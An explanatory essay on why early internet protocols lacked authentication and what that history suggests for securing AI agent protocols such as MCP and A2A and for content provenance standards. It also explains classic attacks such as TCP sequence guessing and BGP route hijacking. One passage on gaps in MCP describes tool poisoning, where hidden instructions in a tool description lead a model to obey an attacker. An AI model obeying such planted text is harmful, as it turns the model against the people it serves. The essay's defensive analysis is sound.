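# Internet protocols built without security, and what they teach about AI agent and content provenance standards

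## What a protocol is, and why the early internet trusted its users

An internet protocol is a shared set of rules for the form and order of the messages that computers send one another. The protocols that carry email and route traffic between networks came into worldwide use in the 1980s and 1990s without a reliable way for a receiver to check who had sent a message. Engineers are still adding such checks decades later. Since 2024, AI companies have released protocols that let AI systems use tools, reach data and communicate with one another. A coalition has also published a standard for recording where images, video and sound came from. Much of the debate over how to secure these newer standards draws on the history of the older ones.

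### How a protocol becomes a standard, and then becomes hard to change

Nearly everything online runs on a pair of protocols, TCP/IP. IP, the Internet Protocol, gives each machine an address and gets small packets of data from one address to another. TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, numbers the data so that the receiving machine can put it back in order and notice if some is missing. Two machines open a TCP connection with three messages. The first machine sends a starting number, the second acknowledges it and sends its own, and the first acknowledges that one. Data can then flow without either machine having to prove who it belongs to.

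No law requires anyone to use TCP/IP, yet it beat OSI, a rival backed by governments. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compare internet protocols with the new ones for AI agents in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, and point out that a protocol often becomes a standard simply because enough people adopt it. Whoever controls the specification then has considerable power without formal authority.

Each user of a protocol gains when others use the same one. This network effect pulls users towards a single protocol, and it also makes a bad protocol hard to replace. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a protocol with no security. Each partner an organisation can reach is worth one unit a year to it, and a secure replacement would be worth five units more. If all 1,000 switch on the same day, each gains five units. If one switches alone, it gains at most five and loses 999. The old protocol can therefore survive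 even if no organisation is careless, because each waits for the others to switch.

Designers can ease this problem with backward compatibility, which lets the new version work with the old. The first mover then loses nothing but gains little, because every exchange with a partner who has not upgraded still uses the old rules and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, attackers can exploit the leftover support for the old version.

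How hard a protocol is to change depends heavily on its installed base, meaning all the systems already running a given version. ARPANET, the US Defense Department research network from which the internet grew, replaced its original protocol with TCP/IP on 1 January 1983. In 1982, a network database listed about 200 host computers, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress. IPv6, the intended successor to the version of IP now in general use, became a standard in 1998 without being compatible with it, and 28 years later it serves about half of internet users. ARPANET was smaller, and it also had a sponsor who could order the change, which the internet of 1998 did not. Lock-in occurs when a design is so hard to change that its users keep it despite faults they know about. A retrofit is a security feature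 added to a protocol already in wide use.

### Checking who is speaking

Most of the missing security consisted of two checks. Authentication means checking who is making a request or a statement. Authorization means deciding what that party, once authenticated, may do. Suppose a bank receives a request over the network to pay 900 dollars from Ana's account to her landlord. The bank has to check whether the request came from Ana (authentication) and whether she may draw on that account (authorization).

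A digital signature helps with the first. Ana's computer holds a secret key, which is a very long number, and a matching public key that she can give to anyone. The computer calculates a code, called the signature, from the message and the secret key, and sends it with the message. The bank uses the message, the signature and the public key to check whether the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. If a thief changes 900 to 9,000 on the way, the check fails.

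The thief could still make a new pair of keys and present the public one as Ana's. A certificate guards against this. It is a statement, signed by an authority the bank already trusts, that a given key belongs to Ana. GAO reported an expert's comparison of a certificate to a driver's licence, with the Department of Motor Vehicles as the authority. Like a licence, a certificate can expire, or its issuer can revoke it.

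None of this establishes authorization. If Ana's brother sent the same request with his own key and valid certificate, the bank would know for certain who was asking for the money, but it should still refuse.

### A network for colleagues

ARPANET started running in 1969, and an informal group of graduate students designed the first protocol its host computers used to communicate. The users were mostly academics. Few people had a computer at home, and hardly anyone expected the public to join. David Clark, an MIT scientist who helped design the internet, told Craig Timberg of the Washington Post that the designers did think about security. *Internet of Crime?* (2015), a blog post on Timberg's article, quotes Clark as saying that they knew untrustworthy people existed and thought they "could exclude them". This was a reasonable plan for a network that people joined through a university or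 a laboratory.

Computing power was scarce too. As late as 1989, a paper by Steven Bellovin, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described encryption devices as expensive, often slow, hard to administer and uncommon outside the military. He reprinted it with a commentary 15 years later, as *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*. According to the reprint, a processor running a million instructions a second took 2.3 milliseconds to perform one encryption with the US government's standard method. That method handles eight bytes at a time, so the machine could have encrypted about 3.5 kilobytes a second if it did nothing else. Bellovin thought this was fast enough for a single calculation at the start of each connection, but it was far too slow to encrypt everything a machine sent.

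Above all, the designers wanted the system to work. Vint Cerf, who designed TCP/IP with Robert Kahn, had spent five years on the project and wanted to see it built and tested. He told Business Insider that stopping to add public-key cryptography, the mathematics behind Ana's signature, would not have helped with that, according to *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, a blog post from the security company KnowBe4. The sites that owned the computers were responsible for security. According to GAO, the reasoning was that each site knew best what protection its own machines needed, and that the Defense Department's research agency was there to foster research, not to run a utility.

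Some computer scientists and engineers were already thinking about network security in the early 1970s. In January 1972, computer scientists at a seminar in Colorado debated something like caller ID for the network, according to Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019). The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy about a parallel Defense Department project to build a network for military and intelligence users, who needed it to be secure. Engineers began designing its encryption in 1973 and had it working by 1976. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) is about the private line interface, an encrypting device developed around 1973 by BBN, the contractor that had built much of ARPANET.

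In 1983 the military moved its operational traffic off ARPANET. Fidler says it did so because it saw the network's growth as a security risk, while GAO attributes the move to heavy use. The move gave an important user with a strong interest in security its own network, while the open network continued without authentication.

The internet then grew from about 200 hosts in 1982 to about 20,000 by early 1987 and more than 60,000 by early 1989.

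### The worm and the paper

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, began copying itself across the internet. The first reports came in at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning the program had reached thousands of machines, which slowed down as copies piled up. It destroyed no files. Press accounts put the number of infected computers at about 6,000, and later histories repeat that figure, but the evidence for it is weak. Someone took an MIT estimate that 10 percent of the machines there had been infected and applied it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

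The worm had four ways to get into a machine. It exploited one programming fault in a mail program and another in a program that gave out information about users. It guessed passwords, with the help of a built-in list of 432 words. It also used trusted hosts, a convenience that let users on one machine work on another without typing a password. Only trusted hosts resembles a weakness in how machines identify each other over a network, so the worm is weaker evidence about protocols than its fame suggests.

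The Morris worm was better evidence of the risk in trusting the network's users. Clark and his colleagues had meant to keep untrustworthy people out, but Morris was exactly the kind of person the network was meant to serve.

Trust also did a lot to stop the worm. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits an "old boy network" of Unix experts, who asked friends and friends of friends until they had a cure and cleared most machines within 48 to 72 hours. Official channels worked less well. Nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole, so users did not know whom to tell, and sites that disconnected to protect themselves lost access to news of the fix. More than a month later, several software vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two faults.

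Many in the community did not want to give up on trust. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* reports that a Cornell commission found Morris responsible but also wrote that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky", because they would also block the flow of information. In January 1989 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the internet's technical development, promised to make the network more resistant to disruption, but warned in the same statement that security might be extremely expensive and might do more harm than good.

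*Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (Bellovin, 1989) appeared that April. Bellovin had written most of it before the worm struck, and he deliberately left out programming faults of the kind the worm used. He wrote about flaws that would remain, in the words of the abstract, "regardless of the correctness of any implementations".

His leading example exploits the trusted-host feature in Berkeley Unix. A server recognised a trusted machine by its IP address, which the sender filled in. An attacker could fill in a false address, and the only remaining obstacle was the three-message opening. The server sent its starting number to the real owner of the address, so the attacker had to acknowledge a number he hadn't seen. Morris had discovered, well before his worm, that this number was easy to guess, because Berkeley systems raised it by a fixed amount every second and by half that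 amount for each new connection. The attacker could therefore open a connection under his own address, read the current number and work out the next. He could then open a second connection in the trusted machine's name, acknowledge the predicted number and send a command, which the server would run.

Better programming alone would not have closed the hole. The TCP specification called for a counter that advanced about 250,000 times a second, much more often than Berkeley's. Bellovin calculated that even with that counter, an attacker who could measure the round trip to within ten milliseconds would have only about 2,500 values to choose from. At five seconds a try, the attacker would have a reasonable chance of success in about two hours and would almost certainly succeed within a day. Bellovin found the same lack of authentication in the protocols that choose routes between networks and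 in the one that delivers mail.

In his 2004 commentary, Bellovin withdrew part of his criticism. Berkeley's software trusted machines by their addresses, but no official standard had approved this, and TCP's designers had never promised that its sequence numbers would be hard to guess. That is fair to the designers, but the protocol still offered no authentication, so programmers who needed it relied on addresses instead.

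Bellovin also conceded that most of the security problems of 2004 came from buggy code. He still thought protocol faults deserved separate attention, because individual bugs are temporary, while a protocol fault is very hard to fix without losing compatibility with systems already in use. He had published a remedy for the guessable numbers in 1996, but eight years later it was still not as widely used as he would have liked.

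### The new protocols

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and services on someone's behalf. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in November 2024, gives agents one format for calling tools and fetching data. Before that, each pairing of agent and tool might have needed its own format. Agent2Agent (A2A), released by Google in April 2025, lets agents communicate with one another. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how each agent publishes a card listing who provides it, what it can do and how to reach it. Content Credentials are signed records of how a photograph, video or recording was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard that defines them.

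Ana's bank has a harder job when she has an agent pay her rent. The bank has to establish that the request came from that agent, that the agent was acting for her, and that she had allowed this payment. Passing authority to an agent is called delegation, and the agent may in turn delegate to another agent.

The installed base is already forming. By February 2026, some 15 months after MCP's release, one count that Bucknall and colleagues cite had found over 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach that many hosts. (A host in 1989 could be a machine that served a whole department, so the comparison flatters MCP somewhat.)

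It is unsettled whether the safety properties of these systems must be fixed before the systems are widely adopted. These properties are authentication, authorization, limits on delegation, and protection for people whose details end up in signed records. Bucknall and colleagues think that neglecting security now risks a deficit that becomes harder to repair with every new user, though they do not claim to have shown that MCP already has one. Cerf, looking back on his own decision to leave cryptography out, said that security "is retrofittable into the internet", but the KnowBe4 post that quoted him questioned this.

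## The case for building safety in before adoption

Cerf was right that engineers can add security to the internet later. Secure versions of its naming system, routing and web protocol have all existed for more than a decade. People who want safety built in before adoption mostly accept this, but they worry that once an insecure protocol is in wide use, thousands or millions of separate organisations each have to decide to install the secure version, and many of them have little reason to. On this view, agent protocols are easiest to secure now, while comparatively few people would have to change anything.

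### Why working fixes go unused

Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles to adopting the secure version of a protocol into practical and economic ones. Practical obstacles make switching harder for organisations that want to do it. Cryptographic checks take computing time, the switch may interrupt a service, and the new version usually has to work alongside the old one. Economic obstacles leave organisations without a reason to try, as when each waits for the others to switch.

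Security is also harder to sell as a retrofit because users of an insecure protocol come to treat its price as normal. Bucknall and colleagues cite research suggesting that these users may then refuse to pay extra for security, even if they would have paid the higher price had nothing cheaper existed.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) uses incentives to explain why a protocol's developer might leave security out. A company building a platform has to win over the firms that make products for it, and security makes those firms' work harder, so the company commonly ignores it at first. Buyers can't tell secure software from insecure software and won't pay more for security. Under these conditions, Anderson and Moore write, "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational. After the company has captured its market, it adds security, often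 more than customers need, because this helps to lock them in.

If that is right, waiting has a downside even when the fix eventually comes, because the platform's owner chooses when it comes and what form it takes. However, Anderson and Moore had commercial products such as Windows in mind. Anyone may implement MCP, so the last step fits it less well, although Bucknall and colleagues worry about how few companies control its development.

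### The adoption threshold

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, put the waiting problem into mathematical form. In a simplified version of their model, a user adopts a security fix when

s + b·f > c

Here s is the benefit of adopting alone, b is the further benefit if everyone adopts, f is the share of users who have already adopted, and c is the cost of adopting.

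Suppose that c is 10, s is 2 and b is 20. The first user to adopt gives up 10 for a benefit of 2, a net loss of 8. If everyone adopts, each user gives up 10 for a benefit of 22, a net gain of 12. Users break even when 2 + 20f equals 10, so f is 0.4, or 40 percent adoption. Below that level, nobody adopts voluntarily, even though everyone would be better off if everyone did. Above it, each new adopter makes the fix more attractive to the rest, and adoption continues until everyone has adopted.

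(The formula assumes that every adopter adds the same benefit. Ozment and Schechter prefer a curve on which early adopters add more than late ones, which lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it.)

Requiring a security feature early is easier because fewer people have to be persuaded to adopt it at a loss. A 40 percent adoption threshold is 400 users in a network of 1,000, but 28,000 servers in a network of the roughly 70,000 potential MCP servers. If the first version of the protocol already requires the feature, there is no threshold, because everyone who joins the network adopts it. Newcomers still bear the burden of adopting it, however, and some may decide not to join.

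A network that has missed this chance can still cross the threshold. A government could fine everyone who fails to adopt. In the example, a fine of more than 8 would be enough, because the first adopter would gain 2 and avoid the fine, for a total above the cost of 10. The government could also compel a little over 40 percent of users to adopt and leave the others to follow. Free tooling could instead lower the cost, c. Cutting c from 10 to 6 lowers the threshold to 20 percent, and cutting it below 2 removes the threshold, because adopting is then worthwhile even for someone who does it alone.

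Some fixes can spread without first reaching a threshold of adoption. SSH, a protocol for controlling a distant computer securely, replaced older tools that exposed passwords to eavesdroppers. People mostly use it to reach machines inside their own organisation, so an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit immediately, even if others did not switch. The new command also worked much like the old ones, so switching took little effort. In the formula, s was already larger than c. Anderson and Moore say the same of IPsec, a set of standards for encrypting and authenticating any internet traffic. But Ozment and Schechter point out that companies used IPsec mainly to connect staff to their own networks, which did nothing to spread it elsewhere.

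Authentication is harder to retrofit than most features. Suppose that some of a bank's customers sign their payment requests and others don't, and the bank receives an unsigned request in Ana's name. It may be a forgery, or Ana may simply not have a key yet. If the bank accepts unsigned requests, a thief can just leave the signature off. If it rejects them, it loses the business of every honest customer who has not adopted signatures. Say that this business would be worth 10 if nobody had adopted, and shrinks as people do. The condition becomes

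2 + 20f > 10 + 10(1 − f)

and the threshold rises from 40 to 60 percent.

SSH avoids this problem by keeping a record of which servers have proved their identity before and requiring them to do so again. That works for people who repeatedly connect to the same few servers, but an agent that deals with strangers has no such record of them.

### DNSSEC and IPv6

Ozment and Schechter used their model to make a forecast about the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names like example.com into IP addresses. An attacker who forges the directory's answers can send visitors to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, a set of extensions published in 2005, adds signatures to the answers. The software that checks them starts with a single public key, which belongs to the root of the directory. It uses the root key to verify the key for .com, the .com key to verify the key for example.com, and that key to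 verify example.com's addresses. If example.com has not signed its addresses, the software can check the chain only as far as .com.

DNSSEC requires domain owners to sign their records and users' software to check the signatures, and each side gains little unless the other acts. Ozment and Schechter compared the two sides to video shops and the owners of video recorders. In 2006 the US government was considering requiring some of its agencies to use DNSSEC and was already funding free software for it. Engineers were also proposing other security features that would be more useful with DNSSEC in place. Ozment and Schechter expected these efforts together to lead to widespread adoption among those who would benefit, though they weren't sure how quickly.

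Twenty years on, few domains are signed with DNSSEC. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), a guest post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, reports that in 2025, 36 percent of users' lookups went through a server that checks signatures (validation), while 7 percent of domains were signed (secure delegation). The lower figure matters more here because, as the trade site CircleID explains, validation depends largely on which server an internet provider has picked, while secure delegation reflects what domain owners chose to do.

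Some of the reasons are practical. Domain owners often have to set DNSSEC up by hand, through more than one company, and a mistake can make a domain unreachable for anyone whose software checks signatures. Automated setup works in several country domains, including those of Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic. But .com, which has 159.4 million names, or 42 percent of all domains, could not use it without the approval of ICANN, the body that coordinates the naming system.

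The Netherlands has done much better, with about 60 percent of .nl domains using DNSSEC by early 2023, according to APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023). This was apparently because of financial and other incentives. The threshold model predicts this effect, since a payment lowers c. Signing in .com also grew, from 1.5 million names at the start of 2020 to about 7 million in 2023, but this is still a small share of all .com names.

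DNSSEC is weaker evidence of lock-in than the 7 percent figure makes it seem. If s + b is smaller than c, the fix isn't worth its cost even when everyone has it, and low adoption isn't a coordination failure. Ozment and Schechter themselves noted that attackers had easier targets than the naming system. The Dutch result doesn't settle the matter, since a large enough payment would also get people to adopt something they had little use for. DNSSEC does show that a mature security standard with government funding can stay below 10 percent adoption for two decades.

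IPv6 is a useful comparison because its main purpose is to provide more addresses, so doubts about the value of security matter less. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who connect to it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10 percent. Google had been recording the figure since 2008.

Even this figure may overstate IPv6 adoption. The network engineer Randy Bush objected that it mostly describes people watching YouTube. He reported in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (2026) that only about 10 percent of traffic used IPv6 at the Seattle internet exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) adds that a single worldwide figure hides much variation between places.

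Bucknall and colleagues blame the slow pace on the burden that incompatibility put on early adopters. IPv6 adoption is better described as slow than stalled, and it has not shown the sudden takeoff past a threshold that the formula predicts. The formula treats all users alike, but a network that has run short of addresses gains more from switching than one with plenty. Differences like this let an upgrade spread gradually, without a single tipping point.

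### Infrastructure for agents

The argument for early action goes beyond the security of messages. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that most AI safety research tries to change how an agent behaves, for example by training it to follow instructions. They compare this to teaching people to drive. Roads also need traffic lights, speed cameras and emergency lanes, which work on every driver, including those who were taught badly. Chan and colleagues call the equivalent for agents "agent infrastructure", meaning the shared protocols and technical systems outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world.

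The proposed infrastructure has three functions. Attribution connects an agent to someone who can answer for it, much as a licence plate connects a car to its owner, and lets others check claims about the agent. Interaction covers the channels through which agents deal with services and with one another, including "oversight layers", which let a person step in and stop an action. Response covers what people do after something goes wrong, such as reporting an incident or reversing a payment.

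The pieces differ in how much they depend on wide adoption. An agent ID is useless if nobody else recognises it, and a communication protocol needs two parties who both use it. An oversight layer helps its first user straight away, and so does a system for undoing an agent's mistakes. Chan and colleagues raise this difference as advice for people with limited resources, and they take no position on what should come first. In the threshold formula, though, the difference considerably narrows the case for urgency. IDs and communication protocols have a small s and a large b, so they are the most likely to fail to spread if they come late, while a company can add an oversight layer at any time.

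Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate entrances to a website or service for agents. The operator could close an agent channel if, say, a malicious program started spreading from agent to agent. When the proposal was written, agents had trouble with web pages designed for people, so agent developers had a reason to want a separate entrance. That reason weakens once agents can use ordinary pages well, so the opportunity to introduce agent channels could pass even if no rival protocol ever locks anyone in.

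Chan and colleagues expect lock-in once bad infrastructure has spread, but they also ask for procedures to update the infrastructure later, acknowledging that some of the early choices will be wrong.

They also warn that a safety feature can be in place without protecting anyone. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often failed to make the checks it advertised, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. A similar scheme for AI agents would do harm if built into a protocol early, because it would spread with the protocol.

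### Gaps in the case for MCP

Bucknall and colleagues list security flaws in MCP and argue that the conditions for a security deficit are in place. They admit they have not shown that a deficit exists, and they call for studies to find out. A list of flaws cannot establish a deficit like the internet's, in which fixes exist but users fail to install them.

Bucknall and colleagues base their suggestions for MCP on the encrypted web, which spread after free certificates, browser warnings and a US government mandate. Someone could offer free, automated scanning and certification of MCP servers. The official software kits could warn users whose agents connect to an uncertified server, and governments or large companies could require certification for critical ones. These measures all depend on people having a secure option to adopt, and Bucknall and colleagues say the specification doesn't yet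 contain one for many critical features.

In some cases nobody knows how to write the safeguard into a protocol. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, and a model that reads the description obeys them. A signature on the tool would identify its author but would not stop the model from obeying. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to phishing, which exploits the person rather than the protocol. Human gullibility changes little over decades, but developers update models every few months, so new weaknesses can appear quickly. A better model can also remove an old weakness without any change to the protocol. Bucknall and colleagues consider authentication and authorization essential but unlikely to be sufficient.

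The argument from history is weaker for tool poisoning. The internet's engineers had working fixes but could not get people to install them, whereas tool poisoning has no complete fix. A rule that safety must come before adoption would therefore mean either waiting an unknown length of time for research or launching with the problem unsolved.

Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to treat the difficulty of securing the internet as a "lower bound" on the difficulty of securing agent protocols. Their evidence is too narrow to support this, because it covers only four upgrades, all of them slow (web encryption, secure routing, DNSSEC and IPv6), and doesn't count those that went well. For example, it omits SSH, which spread without any global mandate.

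## The case for letting protocols spread first and securing them later

MCP's two creators agree that mistakes in a protocol are very hard to undo, but they see this as a reason to put less into the first version. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), a podcast interview, they said that protocol designers have to be "extremely conservative" because developers must keep supporting whatever enters the core. An interviewer asked about finer permissions, which might let an agent read only the emails to a certain person. The creators could see why people wanted this, but before adding it they wanted a concrete problem that the existing rules couldn't solve and a prototype that solved it. In the meantime, anyone could try their own extensions.

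Both sides therefore fear lock-in, but what MCP's creators fear is being stuck with the wrong features.

People who would let protocols spread first also argue from history that a design with more safety features takes longer to finish and is harder to adopt. Users may therefore adopt a simpler rival instead, in which case the safety features protect nobody.

### What made protocols succeed

*What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) uses eight case studies to look for the properties that help a protocol succeed. The Internet Architecture Board, whose predecessor had warned about the cost of security in 1989, published it as RFC 5218.

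A protocol's early success depended most on whether it met a real need and whether its first users benefited before the rest of the internet adopted it. When rivals were equal on both counts, the one with freely available code and specifications often won. Good design and security made little difference. Thaler and Aboba argue that security mattered little because attackers often ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be worth attacking. The web, for example, took off while its protocol, HTTP, had no way to keep a credit card number secret.

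Thaler and Aboba also compared RADIUS with TACACS+, two protocols for checking the credentials of people logging in to a network. Both met a need, and a network could adopt either without waiting for others. TACACS+ supported encryption, while RADIUS did not keep messages confidential and could not authenticate access requests. RADIUS still became more widely used, which Thaler and Aboba attributed to its open specification, code and maintenance.

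This is evidence that security does little to help a protocol at first, not that security hurts it. SSH succeeded because of the security it offered, and so did WEP, the original encryption standard for wifi. WEP's encryption was badly flawed, but each network could turn it on independently and there was no alternative. Thaler and Aboba also chose their cases to illustrate their conclusions, so the cases are not a representative sample.

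After a protocol's initial success, it mattered more whether engineers could change it. SSH's second version fixed flaws in the first, and the wider wifi standard had room to replace WEP. Some early online games attracted players but then failed because they had too little protection against cheating. Thaler and Aboba write that security flaws combined with little room for extension tend to be "deadly".

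### Why OSI, secure email and SET lost

OSI began in 1977, when representatives of the British computer industry proposed an international committee to standardise computer networking. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, blames OSI's failure largely on its openness. Any interested party could take part, and delegates argued even over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". Computer scientists wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first. The committee included both options, which made the standards larger and more complicated.

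In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to buy only computers that used OSI, starting in August 1990. According to Landweber (2015), the internet had already won by then. The Defense Department had paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. In *OSI*, Chiappa (2013) stresses how much TCP/IP's head start in users mattered.

OSI lost because it was slow and complicated and because TCP/IP already had users. Security had little to do with it. One of the few parts of OSI to survive was a security feature, the X.509 certificate format, which internet security still depends on.

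Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM), a set of standards from 1993, let people encrypt and sign their email, with a hierarchy of authorities to issue certificates. PEM was for plain text, but email was just then acquiring MIME, the format that lets a message carry more than text (O'Reilly, *PEM & S/MIME*). S/MIME, which secures messages in the new format, followed in 1998. It had to compete with PGP, which Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. Crocker and Klyne (1998), in *Internet Data Object Security*, complained that the two were competing for dominance after years in which secure email had been hard to use and poorly deployed. Export controls and patents also hindered adoption at first. Those obstacles have since gone, but *SoK*, a 2018 survey of email security by Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, still found only limited use of S/MIME, within large organisations, and even Zimmermann had given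 up on PGP.

Some of the trouble comes from encryption itself. Email providers scan messages for spam and malware, which they can't do if only the recipient can read them. Dukhovni (2021), in *What ever happened to end-to-end email encryption?*, argued that the real barrier was that encrypted messages are almost unusable once stored, partly because most email programs can't search them, rather than the difficulty of getting people's keys.

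Still, advocates of early security would also predict PEM's failure, because PEM was itself a retrofit to email, whose delivery protocol dates from 1982. The better argument for waiting is that PEM's designers were working on a different problem from the one that later became urgent. They wanted to keep messages private and show which person had written them. According to *Why email is hard, part 8* (2015), the most widely used email security protocol is DKIM, which only ties a message to a domain. Clark and colleagues explain that checks on domains grew out of the fight against spam. Engineers who built security into email in 1982 would probably have produced something closer to PEM than to DKIM.

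SET (Secure Electronic Transaction), which Visa and MasterCard released in 1997, is the best example of a very secure design losing to a simpler one. A buyer's computer encrypted the list of goods so that only the shop could read it, encrypted the card details so that only the shop's bank could read them, and signed both. The shop passed the card details on unread, and its bank asked the card's issuer to approve the payment. A thief who broke into the shop's computers would find no card numbers, and someone who had only a stolen number could not place an order. The simpler design was SSL, the encryption already built into web browsers, which protected the number only on its way to the shop.

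Most shops and buyers kept using SSL, probably for practical reasons, according to Jarupunphol and Mitchell's *The Future of SET*. SET required each buyer to create a pair of keys, get a certificate from the bank and install a digital wallet, which made it difficult to shop from any other computer. Shops needed special software, and transactions were slow. Card companies already protected cardholders against fraud, while shops often bore the losses, so the buyers' extra work mainly saved shops money. Thaler and Aboba found that protocols succeed most easily when the people who have to install them also gain the most from them.

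Visa and MasterCard put a lot of effort into SET. Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!* reported 82 MasterCard pilots in 32 countries, including one with 100,000 cardholders, and quoted a Visa executive who admitted that "our expectations were unrealistic". In American Banker's *SET Is Nearly Ready to Go, But Will It Ignite the Marketplace?*, a former Visa employee wondered whether security was what kept shoppers away. SET's complexity may also have made it less secure. In *SET*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Tygar (1997) was certain that such a complicated protocol had flaws, though he did not claim to have broken it.

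SET lost to SSL, another security protocol, so its failure doesn't support launching without security. It does suggest that users should not have to set up the security themselves. An agent protocol would run the same risk as SET if every user had to obtain a certificate, but would be more like SSL if its official software managed the keys automatically.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that underlies this dispute. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

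A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Building a safety feature into a protocol now costs

c + q·L

Here c is the cost of including the feature from the start, q is the chance that the early design is wrong, and L is the cost of being stuck with a wrong design. (In this formula c is a cost to the whole network, not to a single user as in the adoption threshold.) Waiting costs

p·C

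where p is the chance that the feature proves necessary and C is the cost of retrofitting it later.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that c is 5, L is 100, p is 0.6 and C is 50. Waiting then costs 30. If q, the chance that the early design is wrong, is 10 percent, acting now costs 5 + 10, or 15, and is the better choice. If q is 40 percent, acting now costs 45, and waiting is better. The two options cost the same when q is 25 percent. Someone can therefore accept that retrofits are very expensive and still prefer to wait, because they doubt that anyone knows the right design yet.

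One of MCP's early security choices did go wrong. In March 2025 the specification added optional authorization rules, which relied on a method for new applications to register with a server automatically. Many server developers lacked the expertise to implement this method correctly. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that tested public servers using authorization and found a registration flaw in 96.6 percent of them. The specification switched to a different method that November but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing systems would still work.

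This supports the creators' caution, especially as they had told Latent Space that authorization was more "top down" than their usual practice of waiting for a proven need. But L was modest here, because the replacement took only eight months. Waiting would also have left servers without a common method of authorization.

The calculation leaves out the harm people suffer while a protocol lacks protection. If that harm is H, the expected loss from waiting is p·(C + H). In the example with a 40 percent chance of a wrong design, acting early becomes the better choice when H is above 25.

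It also leaves out the risk that a safer protocol loses to a simpler one. The safer protocol's developers have then spent 5 for nothing, and the winner still has an expected retrofit cost of 30, for a total of 35. This risk matters less than the history of SET might suggest, because if the chance of a wrong design is 10 percent, acting early is still better unless the safer protocol has more than a 75 percent chance of losing.

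Waiting lowers q, because developers see how people use and attack the protocol, but each new server raises C. Waiting therefore makes sense only while the learning is worth more than the rise in the cost of a retrofit. A few months' delay to test a design is much easier to defend than a delay until the protocol is dominant.

### Reserving a place for security

Advocates of early action can reply that designers could start with a small hook instead of a complete security system. For example, they could reserve a field in each message for the identity of the agent and of the person it acts for, and decide later what goes in it. The field is easy to add, and there is little design to get wrong. Suppose the hook costs 1 and lowers the cost of a later retrofit from 50 to 20. The expected total is 1 + 0.6 × 20, or 13, which is less than the cost of waiting without a hook or of building the full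 feature now at either value of q in the example.

Collingridge's own advice was similar: he favoured decisions that people could easily reverse. Thaler and Aboba advise anyone evaluating a new protocol to ask whether it leaves enough room to fix deficiencies later. MCP's creators said that developers could already extend every structure a server returns. A reserved field would help a little more, because everyone would know where to look for an agent's identity.

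It is unclear how much a hook for adding security later helps. Email has long had one, because a program can add a new line to a message's header and older programs ignore it. DKIM's designers put their signatures there, so they didn't need a new version of email. The hook made the fix easier to write and install, but the adoption threshold remained. Requiring every receiver to check the field from the first day would remove that threshold, but it would also force the designers to decide at the start what counts as a valid identity, which the hook was meant to let them postpone.

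## Internet routing: from S-BGP to RPKI

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which internet addresses they can reach. BGP dates from 1989 and has no built-in way to check whether a network's announcements are true. In 2000, three researchers published a thorough fix called S-BGP, but almost no networks adopted it. Engineers have since spent two decades getting a more limited fix, RPKI, into use.

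### How a false route diverts traffic

Each network in the routing system has an autonomous system (AS) number. A network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to. Each announcement carries a list of AS numbers, called the path. A neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the front of the path and passes the announcement on. The last number on the path identifies the origin, the network where the addresses are supposed to be.

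Suppose Ana's bank runs AS 64496 and holds the address block 203.0.113.0/24. (Engineers reserve these numbers for examples.) The "/24" means that addresses in the block share the first 24 of their 32 bits, so the block contains the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. The bank announces the block to its provider, AS 64497, which passes the route to AS 64500, the company that connects Ana to the internet. AS 64500 receives the path "64497 64496" and sends Ana's traffic for the bank to AS 64497.

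An attacker who controls AS 64510 now announces 203.0.113.0/25, the first 128 addresses of the bank's block. If the bank's website is at 203.0.113.10, Ana's company has two routes to it. Routers always choose the most specific route, meaning the one for the smallest block that contains the address. This rule lets an organisation route part of a large block through a different provider, but here it sends Ana's traffic to the attacker. The bank's own route stays in place everywhere, but routers that have accepted the /25 don't use it for half of the bank's addresses.

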